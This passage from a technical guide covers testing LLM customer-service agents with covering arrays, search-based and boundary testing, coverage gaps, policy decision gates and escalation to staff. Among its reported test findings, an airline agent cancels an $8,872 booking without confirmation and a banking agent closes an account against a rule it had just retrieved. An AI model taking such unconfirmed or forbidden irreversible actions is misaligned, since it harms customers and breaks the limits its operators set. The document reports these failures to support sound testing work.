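When an agent fails only some of the time, the covering array loses most of its advantage, and the number of conversations matters far more than how the team chooses them. If a pair of values causes a failure in 20% of the conversations that contain it, one pass through the nine-row table has a 20% chance of detecting the failure, and nine random requests have an 18% chance. Running all 81 possible requests once gives an 87% chance, compared with 84% for 81 random requests.

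### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Covering more combinations is useful only if it reveals more faults. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined this relation in eight open-source programs, including the search tool grep, the website system Drupal and the Linux kernel. They generated 295,624 sets of 2 to 50 tests, some at random. They built the others one test at a time, drawing 30 random candidates and keeping the one that differed most from the tests already chosen. They measured how closely coverage tracked the share of known faults that each set detected, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1.

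With random sets and an input model that included all of a program's conditions, the share of t-way combinations covered scored 0.89 for flex and sed, two text-processing tools, and 0.82 for Drupal, but only 0.39 for grep and 0.25 for make, a tool for building programs. The choice of conditions also mattered. The score for grep rose to 0.95 when the model included only the first 80% of its conditions. For sed, the relation disappeared when the model included only the first 40%.

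Qin and colleagues concluded that the share of value combinations a test set covers is a valid predictor of fault detection. A stricter measure, which counts only the groups of conditions for which the set covers every combination, was 0 for the full grep model. A team should therefore report how many combinations its tests cover as well as how many groups are complete. Measures of how much the tests differ from one another usually took less computation.

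Part of the relation may come from the number of tests, because larger sets cover more combinations and also detect more faults. Another measure in the study, which scores a set by how rarely its tests repeat a combination, supports this explanation. That measure tends to fall as a set grows, yet it tracked fault detection almost as closely as coverage did, with scores of 0.80 for flex and 0.81 for sed. The researchers didn't build any of the sets as covering arrays, so the study can't show whether a covering array does better than the same number of random tests.

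For Drupal, the Linux kernel and the software package BusyBox, a test counted as detecting a fault if it contained a combination known to trigger that fault. This assumes that the combination triggers the fault every time and that the tester recognises the fault. Agents often fail only some of the time under the same combination, and in ways the tester does not recognise.

### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

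Another way to run fewer tests is to test the small combinations and predict the results of the larger ones. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, tried this on four image models and one text model. They applied distortions such as blur, brightness changes or typing errors to the inputs, each at five levels of severity. Counting absence as a sixth level, three distortions have 216 possible settings. They ran the 91 settings with at most two distortions, then trained a separate model on the results to predict accuracy for the 125 settings with all three.

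Overall error was less than 7%, although the estimate for one group of severe settings was off by up to 11 percentage points. The method reduced the number of runs of the tested models by 60–80%. It also gave better predictions than training on the same number of randomly chosen settings.

A store could treat one value of each condition as ordinary and run every request with at most two unusual values. This would take 33 of its 81 requests. If one of them failed, at most two unusual values could be responsible, so the cause would be easier to find than if a row of a covering array failed. But this method would take 631 requests for the larger model, almost ten times as many as the 64-row table.

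The predictions are also likely to work less well for refunds. An image model usually becomes less accurate as a picture gets blurrier, so its accuracy on mild distortions helps predict its accuracy on severe ones. A refund agent, however, might handle every pair of unusual values and fail only when three occur together, in which case none of the 33 requests would give any sign of the failure.

### Searching for failures

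Covering arrays and random tests don't use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. *STELLAR*, the framework that turns rows of features into messages, does this with an evolutionary search:

1. Choose 20 random combinations of features, and have a language model write a request for each.
2. Send the requests to the assistant and score its replies.
3. Select requests with poor replies, exchange some of their features, and change a few others at random.
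4. Test the new requests, keep those with the worst replies, and repeat until the time runs out.

For example, the search might take two failed requests, one for a highly rated Italian restaurant and one for a cheap bar, and swap the types of food. It removes new requests that are too similar to existing ones.

The researchers, including three from BMW, tested BMW's in-car navigation assistant and an open-source assistant that recommends businesses listed on Yelp. Their input model had 13 features. Six described details of the place, such as its type, rating and parking; four described the style of the request; and three added errors, such as missing words or words that sound alike. These features form 11,664,000 combinations, but there was time for only about 1,000 tests per run.

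The search found more failures than random testing and a 4-way combinatorial method on every assistant and model. Across the study, it found 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines on average, and up to 4.3 times as many. In the navigation tests, the share of its requests that failed ranged from 24% with GPT-5-chat to 39% with the much smaller Mistral 7B.

The study also included safety questions, where the failure rate ranged from 27% to 80%. ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through combinations of features, beat the random and 4-way tests on only two of six models, and the three methods otherwise performed about equally well. But the 4-way method did not have to cover every combination, so it may have been weaker than a complete covering array.

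These counts depend on a judge, GPT-4o mini, that makes many mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was 0.71 for navigation and 0.79 for safety. If false alarms and misses were equally common, a score of 0.71 would mean that about 29% of the reported failures were not real. The navigation score came from only 30 conversations, which ten people at BMW had rated.

Guided search can make this problem worse because it looks for replies with low scores, whether the assistant or the judge is at fault. It may therefore concentrate on requests that the judge misunderstands. In the navigation tests, a program reduced this risk by comparing the recommended place with the request. But a reply could also fail for being too wordy or not offering a next step, so failure in those tests covered much more than errors like a wrong refund.

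The search also works best when replies can be wrong to different degrees, because it can then move gradually towards worse ones. For example, a reply that gets only a restaurant's rating wrong scores better than one that gets the rating, food and price wrong. But a store's agent may give the right refund for a dollar order without a promotion and for a euro order with one. Neither result is evidence that a dollar order with a promotion will fail, so the search may do no better than random testing until it happens to try that combination.

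### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Suppose the agent always mishandles dollar orders with an expired promotion. Once the search found one such request, it would probably keep those two values and vary the shipment and payment, because the new requests would also fail. It could eventually find nine failures, all with the same cause. Only test 2 in the nine-row pairwise table would fail, but it would reveal the same fault.

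In the first study, random and 4-way tests found more varied failures than the search on four of the six models in the safety tests. With DeepSeek-V2-16B, for example, each reached 89% of the groups of similar failures, while the search reached 79%. The search did at least as well on the navigation assistants. A BMW testing expert confirmed that all nine types of failure the researchers identified in these assistants were realistic, including two that earlier testing had not found. In one of these, the assistant told the user to "apply the filter 'payment:card'", an instruction meant for the system.

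Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, changed the search to look for variety as well. The new version stores earlier failures and favours requests unlike them. It also regularly replaces some passing requests. Each replacement is whichever of several random candidates is least like the stored failures.

They ran more than a million tests on five systems. They compared variety using equal numbers of failures from each method, so that a method would not look more varied simply because it had found more failures. The table gives the average number of failures per run, followed by the share of failure groups reached.

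| System | Original search | Search for variety | 4-way tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open-source | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) | 48 (85%) | 50 (82%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) | 122 (94%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 57 (28%) | 25 (54%) |
| Safety questions | 207 (50%) | 120 (58%) | 83 (61%) | 77 (65%) |

The original search found the most failures in all four cases, but the new version found more kinds of failure. Random testing still found the most varied failures in the car-control and safety tests. On the open-source car controls, the 4-way tests found more than twice as many failures as random testing, but those failures fell into only about half as many groups. So a method can cover combinations systematically and still keep finding the same few problems.

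On BMW's own car-control prototype, the methods differed much less. The search for variety found 147 failures on average, compared with 144 for random tests and 138 for 4-way tests. The original search was significantly better than random and 4-way testing with only one of the three models.

An expert examined the failures of the BMW prototype running on GPT-5 and found that the most common was ignoring part of a request, especially when the user asked for several changes. When a user asked to turn off two lights and set the seat heating to low, the assistant left both lights on and increased the heating. This resembles the way models drop rules from a long list, but it doesn't show whether those three changes interfered with one another or whether any three changes would have led to a similar failure.

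If all nine pairwise tests in the store's covering array pass, the team can state that every pair of values in its model appeared in at least one successful test. A search that finds no failures does not support that statement unless the team also records which combinations the search tried. A search that finds many failures also does not show how often customers will encounter them, because it is designed to repeat the kinds of request that failed.

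A store could use both methods by starting the search with a covering array instead of 20 random combinations. This would guarantee the coverage and leave the remaining runs for exploring any failures. But the search creates new requests as it goes, so the store couldn't work out the expected refunds in advance and would need the reference program to calculate them.

### Testing the boundaries of a policy

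Other tools look for the points where an agent's policy requires it to change its behaviour. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AGENTEVAL, which has access only to the chat. It holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations with the agent and uses them to draw a graph of what the agent does, such as looking up a booking or asking for confirmation, and which user actions lead from one step to the next. It then writes tests that disrupt one action, for example by having a customer confirm a cancellation before the agent has asked for confirmation.

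The researchers tested airline, retail, telephone and banking agents from τ³-bench, a later version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark. Up to 50 tests per agent covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 different boundaries. Tests that a language model wrote from the exploratory conversations alone covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer. Tests that disrupted a randomly chosen point in a conversation were less effective still, covering 6.2 to 14.8 fewer.

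The boundary tests also found real faults, which a person confirmed in 43 test runs across five repetitions with all four agents. In one run, the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, so it was too late when the customer withdrew the request in the next message. In another, the banking agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was on its way, even though it had just retrieved the rule against doing so.

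The researchers also planted faults in the agents, using only faults that could show up in the conversation. On average, the tests caught 28 of 32 faults in the agents' instructions but only 17 of 29 in their tools, partly because the retail agent often worked out the correct value despite a faulty tool. AGENTEVAL's judge is given only the conversation, so it can't detect a tool that silently records the wrong refund. To catch such errors, a store would also need to check the final database.

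*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second tool from largely the same team, which starts with individual rules. A language model extracts the rules from the agent's replies, and each rule contains one condition and the behaviour it requires. The tool writes some tests from the rules alone. For others, it adds one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail or setting an amount to zero. In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions formed 11,466 pairs, but a run could try only 400.

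AdaT² chooses statements unlike those it has already used and learns which instructions tend to produce usable tests. It favours instructions whose tests the agent passes, because a test the agent fails may itself contain a mistake. The search in *STELLAR* instead favours failures. AdaT²'s preference could steer it away from real faults, but tests with added instructions still accounted for 10 of the 12 runs in which an expert confirmed a real fault.

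| Result | AdaT² | AGENTEVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Tests across the four agents | 1,176 | 350 |
| Valid tests with a documented expected outcome | 63–83% | 48–68% |
| Runs with a confirmed fault in the original agents | 12 | 6 |
| Planted airline faults detected | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Planted retail faults detected | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

AdaT² found more faults than AGENTEVAL, but it ran more than three times as many tests. On the original agents, about 1.0% of AdaT²'s tests revealed a confirmed fault, compared with 1.7% of AGENTEVAL's. AdaT²'s clearest advantage is that more of its tests check for behaviour that the agent's instructions, tools or documents require. Many of AGENTEVAL's tests check only for general good practice, such as asking for a missing value.

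Neither tool systematically combines the conditions of a request. AGENTEVAL disrupts one action at a time, and AdaT² pairs a condition with a way of changing the test, not with a second condition. Either tool can still find an interaction by chance, as AGENTEVAL did with the account closure and the replacement card. But Lin and colleagues compared the tools using planted faults that each changed a single passage of the policy, so the detection rates don't measure how many interaction failures either tool would find.

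Each tool also tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries it reached. For a 30-day return limit, that could mean checking that the agent refuses a return on day 31 but not that it accepts one on day 30. A store could instead use the statements from AdaT² to find conditions missing from its input model. It would have to check those statements against the written policy, because an agent that misunderstands a rule will also describe it wrongly. It could then include both sides of each limit in a covering array, which would combine them with every shipment, currency, promotion and payment method.

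## Handling the combinations that no test covered

Even a good set of tests leaves most of the larger combinations untried. The store's nine pairwise tests miss 72 of its 108 triples, and a team that wrote its tests by hand has probably missed many pairs as well. The team can measure which combinations its tests miss before deciding how to handle them.

### Measuring the gaps

*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of all possible t-way combinations that a set of tests contains. Suppose the store already has four hand-written tests.

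| Test | Shipment | Currency | Promotion | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One parcel | Euros | None | Card |
| B | Split, all delivered | Euros | None | Card |
| C | One parcel | Dollars | None | Gift card |
| D | One parcel | Euros | Expired | Card |

The four tests contain six pairs each, but seven of the 24 are repeats, so the tests cover 17 of the 54 pairs (31%). They cover 14 of the 108 triples (13%). No test combines a foreign currency with a promotion or a split order. A fifth test, with a fully delivered split order, dollars, an expired promotion and mixed payment, would add six new pairs and raise pair coverage to 43%.

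*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, 2013) recommends this approach to organisations that already have many tests and don't want to replace them with a covering array. The calculation needs only the table of tests, so a team can do it before running any tests. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists results for test sets that engineers designed by conventional methods.

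| Test set | Pairs | Triples | 4-way | 5-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |
| Data analytics at Adobe (six sets) | 12–65% | 1–39% | not reported | not reported |

The spacecraft software had 82 variables and 7,489 tests. Engineers had written the tests to check normal operation, faults and performance, without trying to cover combinations. The tests still covered 94% of the roughly 14,800 pairs of variable values, which is impressive, but that leaves nearly 900 pairs untested if all of them are possible.

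*Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) describes the untested combinations as the place to look for problems and the tested ones as those for which the code works. The second description is too strong for an agent, because its results vary between runs. A store should therefore count a combination as covered only after enough successful runs.

### Gaps in the agent's own software

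Programmers more often measure how much of the code their tests reach. This measure tells them little about a neural network because, as Kuhn points out, the network's behaviour depends on its training while its code stays the same. But an agent also includes ordinary code that reads the model's output, calls tools and decides what happens next.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined this code in ten widely used open-source agents. The researchers sampled 700 decision points that depend on the model's output and counted a point as fully covered if the developers' tests had produced every possible outcome.

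| Decision points | Fully covered | Partly covered | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 700 | 26% | 25% | 50% |
| The 98 that control orchestration | 14 | 22 | 62 |

Orchestration code coordinates the agent's steps. Tests may cover little of it because its decisions depend on everything that has happened so far, which is hard to reproduce. Tests did better on decisions that enforce a policy, fully covering 15 of 30. When the researchers planted small faults in the code that handles model output, the existing tests caught only about a third of them on average.

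These figures measure single decisions, so the coverage of combinations could be worse. Two tests can cover both answers to "is the order in dollars?" and two more can cover both answers to "has the promotion expired?" without any test combining a dollar order with an expired promotion. Bhardwaj's measure of tool coverage has a similar weakness, because it counts a returns tool as covered after a single simple call.

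For ordinary programs, high input coverage can guarantee that tests reach every branch. According to Kuhn, the guarantee holds when the share of combinations tested and the smallest share that triggers any branch add up to more than 100%. For example, if tests cover 80% of the combinations and 25% of the combinations trigger a branch, the two groups must overlap, so the tests reach that branch. The guarantee fails for branches that depend on a model's output, because the same request can produce different outputs.

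### Ranking the gaps

A team with thousands of untested triples has to choose where to start. Its logs show how often each combination occurs, but it should also consider what a mistake would cost and whether the store could reverse it. The expected yearly loss from a combination is

L = n × q × c × (1 − r),

where n is the number of requests with that combination, q is the failure rate, c is the cost of one wrong action and r is the share of that cost the store can recover. Nobody knows q for an untested combination, so the team can start with the same guess for all of them, here 10%.

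| Untested combination | Requests a year | Likely mistake | Cost | Recovered | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yen, running promotion | 2,000 | Rounding error | €0.10 | 0% | €20 |
| Dollars, both payment methods | 800 | Gift card's share goes to the bank card | €20 | 80% | €320 |
| Yen, one parcel in transit | 60 | Refund for a parcel that later arrives | €120 | 25% | €540 |

The rarest combination should come first, because its mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse. But this order depends on the guess. If the agent failed at least 1.7 times as often on the dollar orders as on the parcels in transit, the dollar orders would be the greater risk. Running one test of each combination 14 times would cost about $17 at Yao and colleagues' price, and would replace the guess with some evidence.

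A combination that never appears in the logs can still occur. If 100,000 logged returns contain no example, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000, so it could use three a year as a cautious estimate.

Averages can also make a rare disaster look acceptable. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an agent is ready for use, with the option of a separate limit on the probability of a severe failure. A store could apply the same idea by testing every combination that could lead to a refund above €1,000, however rare the combination.

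### Moving interacting rules into code

The store can also have a tool calculate the refund from the order number and the item, so that the agent no longer has to combine the discount, exchange rate and payment methods itself. The tool gives the same answer every time, so testing each combination once is enough. At a thousand calculations a second, a computer could compare the tool with the reference program on all 16.8 million combinations in under five hours. The store would still have to fill any gaps in its policy first, and the agent would still have to choose the right item.

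Code can also check an agent's decisions before they take effect. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a "decision gate" that does this in several steps:

1. Before the agent goes into use, a language model turns the written policy into yes-or-no questions, a logical expression that combines the answers, and code that checks dates, amounts and other recorded facts.
2. When the agent tries to change a record, the code looks for violations.
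3. A second model answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.
4. If the action fails either check, the agent receives an explanation and can try again.
5. After two rejections, the agent's next attempt goes through without a check.

A logical expression can represent rules that a simple checklist can't. For example, the airline allows a cancellation if any one of these is true: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. But the expression that the model wrote for cancellations left out the separate questions about these four conditions and kept only one, which asked whether at least one condition was met. So the second model still had to combine the conditions,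 although the code also checked those that the records could settle.

The researchers tried the gate on the airline tasks from τ²-Bench with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50% |
| Second model's questions only | 57% |
| Code checks only | 68% |
| Full gate | 72% |
| Every change rejected once, right or wrong | 50% |

Code provided most of the benefit. Code alone and the full gate differed on only two of the 50 tasks, and each version ran once, so the difference may be due to chance. Simply giving GPT-4.1 a second try did not help, but it helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate did.

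The share of airline tasks completed in all three runs rose for four of the six models and fell for the other two. On the telephone-support tasks, all eight models improved, by an average of 17 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. For these tasks, the gate also checked whether an agent was giving up too early, so the gain doesn't show that agents handled combinations of rules better. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

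Many errors still get past the gate. Of 101 incorrect actions that the researchers examined, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the policy and not what the customer wanted. For example, an agent could return Dana's lamp instead of her clock without breaking any rule.

Rules in code can also interact badly with one another. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) turned the airline and retail policies into rules that block forbidden tool calls without using a model. The share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. The airline agent also made only a third as many record-changing calls, but completed at least as many tasks.

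Before enforcing the rules, Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail ones. One draft required customers to prove their identity before the agent could use any tool, including the tools that check identity. An automatic check caught such faults, but it examined one rule at a time. It could therefore miss interaction failures between rules, where each rule prevents the call that would satisfy the other. Checking every pair of rules is more practical than testing every combination of conditions in requests, because a policy has relatively few rules. The ten final airline rules form 45 pairs. The 45 rules in *LEANGUARD* (2026), which cover three τ²-Bench policies and were corrected by hand, form at most 990.

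### Splitting a request into parts

Another response is to give the agent less to handle at once. Li and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by splitting a crowded web page. An agent can safely handle tasks separately when neither affects the other, as when a customer wants to return a clock and change the delivery address on a different order.

Handling the parts of a request separately can fail when one rule applies to both. Suppose the store withdraws the discount if the remaining items cost less than €100, and the customer returns both €40 items from the earlier €100 order. The customer paid €80 after the discount and keeps a €20 vase, now at full price, so the refund should be €60. If the agent calculates each return from the original order, it refunds €20 per item, or only €40 in total. If it updates the order after the first return and then handles the second, it refunds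 €20 and then €40, which is correct.

A system that splits requests therefore needs to know which parts depend on others. *EffGen* (2026) draws a graph of these dependencies, so that a part can run after the ones it depends on. But a model that misses a dependency will draw the wrong graph. Splitting can also hide a rule that applies to the whole request, as with the airline upgrade followed by a flight change.

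Splitting helps less when all the conditions apply to one item. The agent can look up the discount, calculate the item's share and convert the currency in separate steps, but an early mistake will still carry through to the refund.

### Sending unfamiliar combinations to a person

The store can also check each live request against its tests before the agent acts. A program lists the combinations of conditions in the request, and if any is not among those that passed, a staff member takes over.

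*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for this comparison, *set difference combinatorial coverage*, which is the share of combinations in one data set that are absent from another. If this month's returns contain 50 different pairs and the tests include 45 of them, the result is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%.

Kuhn gives an example in which this measure matched a model's performance. Researchers trained models to find aircraft in two sets of satellite images, 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did no worse on the southern ones. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs of image features found in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2% of those found in the southern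 set. A single comparison like this is suggestive at best.

The staff's workload depends on how much the store has tested. In the earlier example with 20 conditions, about 7.5% of requests have three or more unusual values. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 100,000 requests a year and ten minutes per review.

| Combinations tested | Requests sent to staff | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|
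| Every pair | 7,500 | 1,250 hours |
| Every triple | 1,600 | 265 hours |

Adapting Cohen and colleagues' argument to triples shows that 69 tests are enough to cover every triple of 20 two-value conditions. Running each test 14 times would cost about $590, so testing triples is much cheaper than having staff review them, provided the agent passes.

Staff also have limited time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that a question the agent could have answered itself may delay one that needs a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of sending a case to an expert as dependent on the expert's workload. Unusual combinations become more common during a sale, so the store might receive more cases than its staff can handle.

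Some unfamiliar requests aren't worth reviewing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error).

If a review costs €5 and a mistake would cost €10, the agent should handle the request itself as long as it is right at least half the time. For a possible €120 loss on a parcel in transit, it would need to be right about 96% of the time.

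Agents estimate these chances poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that some models tended to act even when told their accuracy was about 55%, while others tended to hand over the decision even at 90%. Most also overestimated their own accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues found that this affects how much human review is needed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate at auditing medical records, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But when the models' stated confidence determined which cases went to a person, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Claude's to reach 76% reliability. A check based on tested combinations does not rely on the agent's confidence.

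This method relies on the program reading the conditions correctly. Suppose the program mistakes an unusual value for an ordinary one 5% of the time. A request with three unusual values then has a 14% chance of appearing to have two or fewer. If the store has tested only pairs, about 870 requests a year that should go to staff would reach the agent instead. The opposite mistake wastes time. If the program mistakes 1% of ordinary values for unusual ones, it will send staff about 3,700 extra requests, because each request has many ordinary values to misread.

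The program should therefore take currency, delivery dates and payments directly from the database. If it uses the agent's summary instead, an agent that mistakes a parcel in transit for a delivered one will act on that mistake and still pass the check. Yu and colleagues avoid this by accepting facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. No such check will detect a condition that is missing from the input model.

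### What a release record can state

When the store decides to release its agent, it should record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Chatrath and colleagues recommend separating evidence from assumptions and identifying the exact version of everything involved. The record for the store's larger model might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input model | Version 3; twelve conditions with four values each |
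| Strength | Every pair; every triple of shipment, currency and promotion |
| Exclusions | Returns of several items; conversations in languages other than English |
| Versions | Language model, instructions, tools, policy and simulated customer |
| Runs | 64 tests, 14 times each; 896 conversations |
| Failures left open | Expired promotion with mixed payment: wrong refund in 9 of 56 conversations |
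| Temporary measure | Staff handle all requests with that pair |
| Assumption | Staff resolve 95% of the requests they receive correctly |

Each pair occurs in 56 of these conversations, so the store has a 94% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate but only a 43% chance of detecting a 1% rate. The store can therefore record that a pair passed 56 times, but not that it never fails.

The store should also measure the final arrangement on new cases. If it calculates the success rate from the same conversations it used to decide which requests go to staff, the rate will probably be too high. Chatrath and colleagues used half of their 750 medical cases to choose when a person should step in and the other half to check that choice.

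They also distinguish between changes that require new tests and those that don't. If the store revises its estimate of how often staff are right, it can recalculate the overall success rate from the existing results. If it corrects an expected refund, it can grade the saved conversations again, as long as they contain the necessary information. But if it changes the language model, the instructions or the tools, or starts accepting a new currency, it has to run the tests again.
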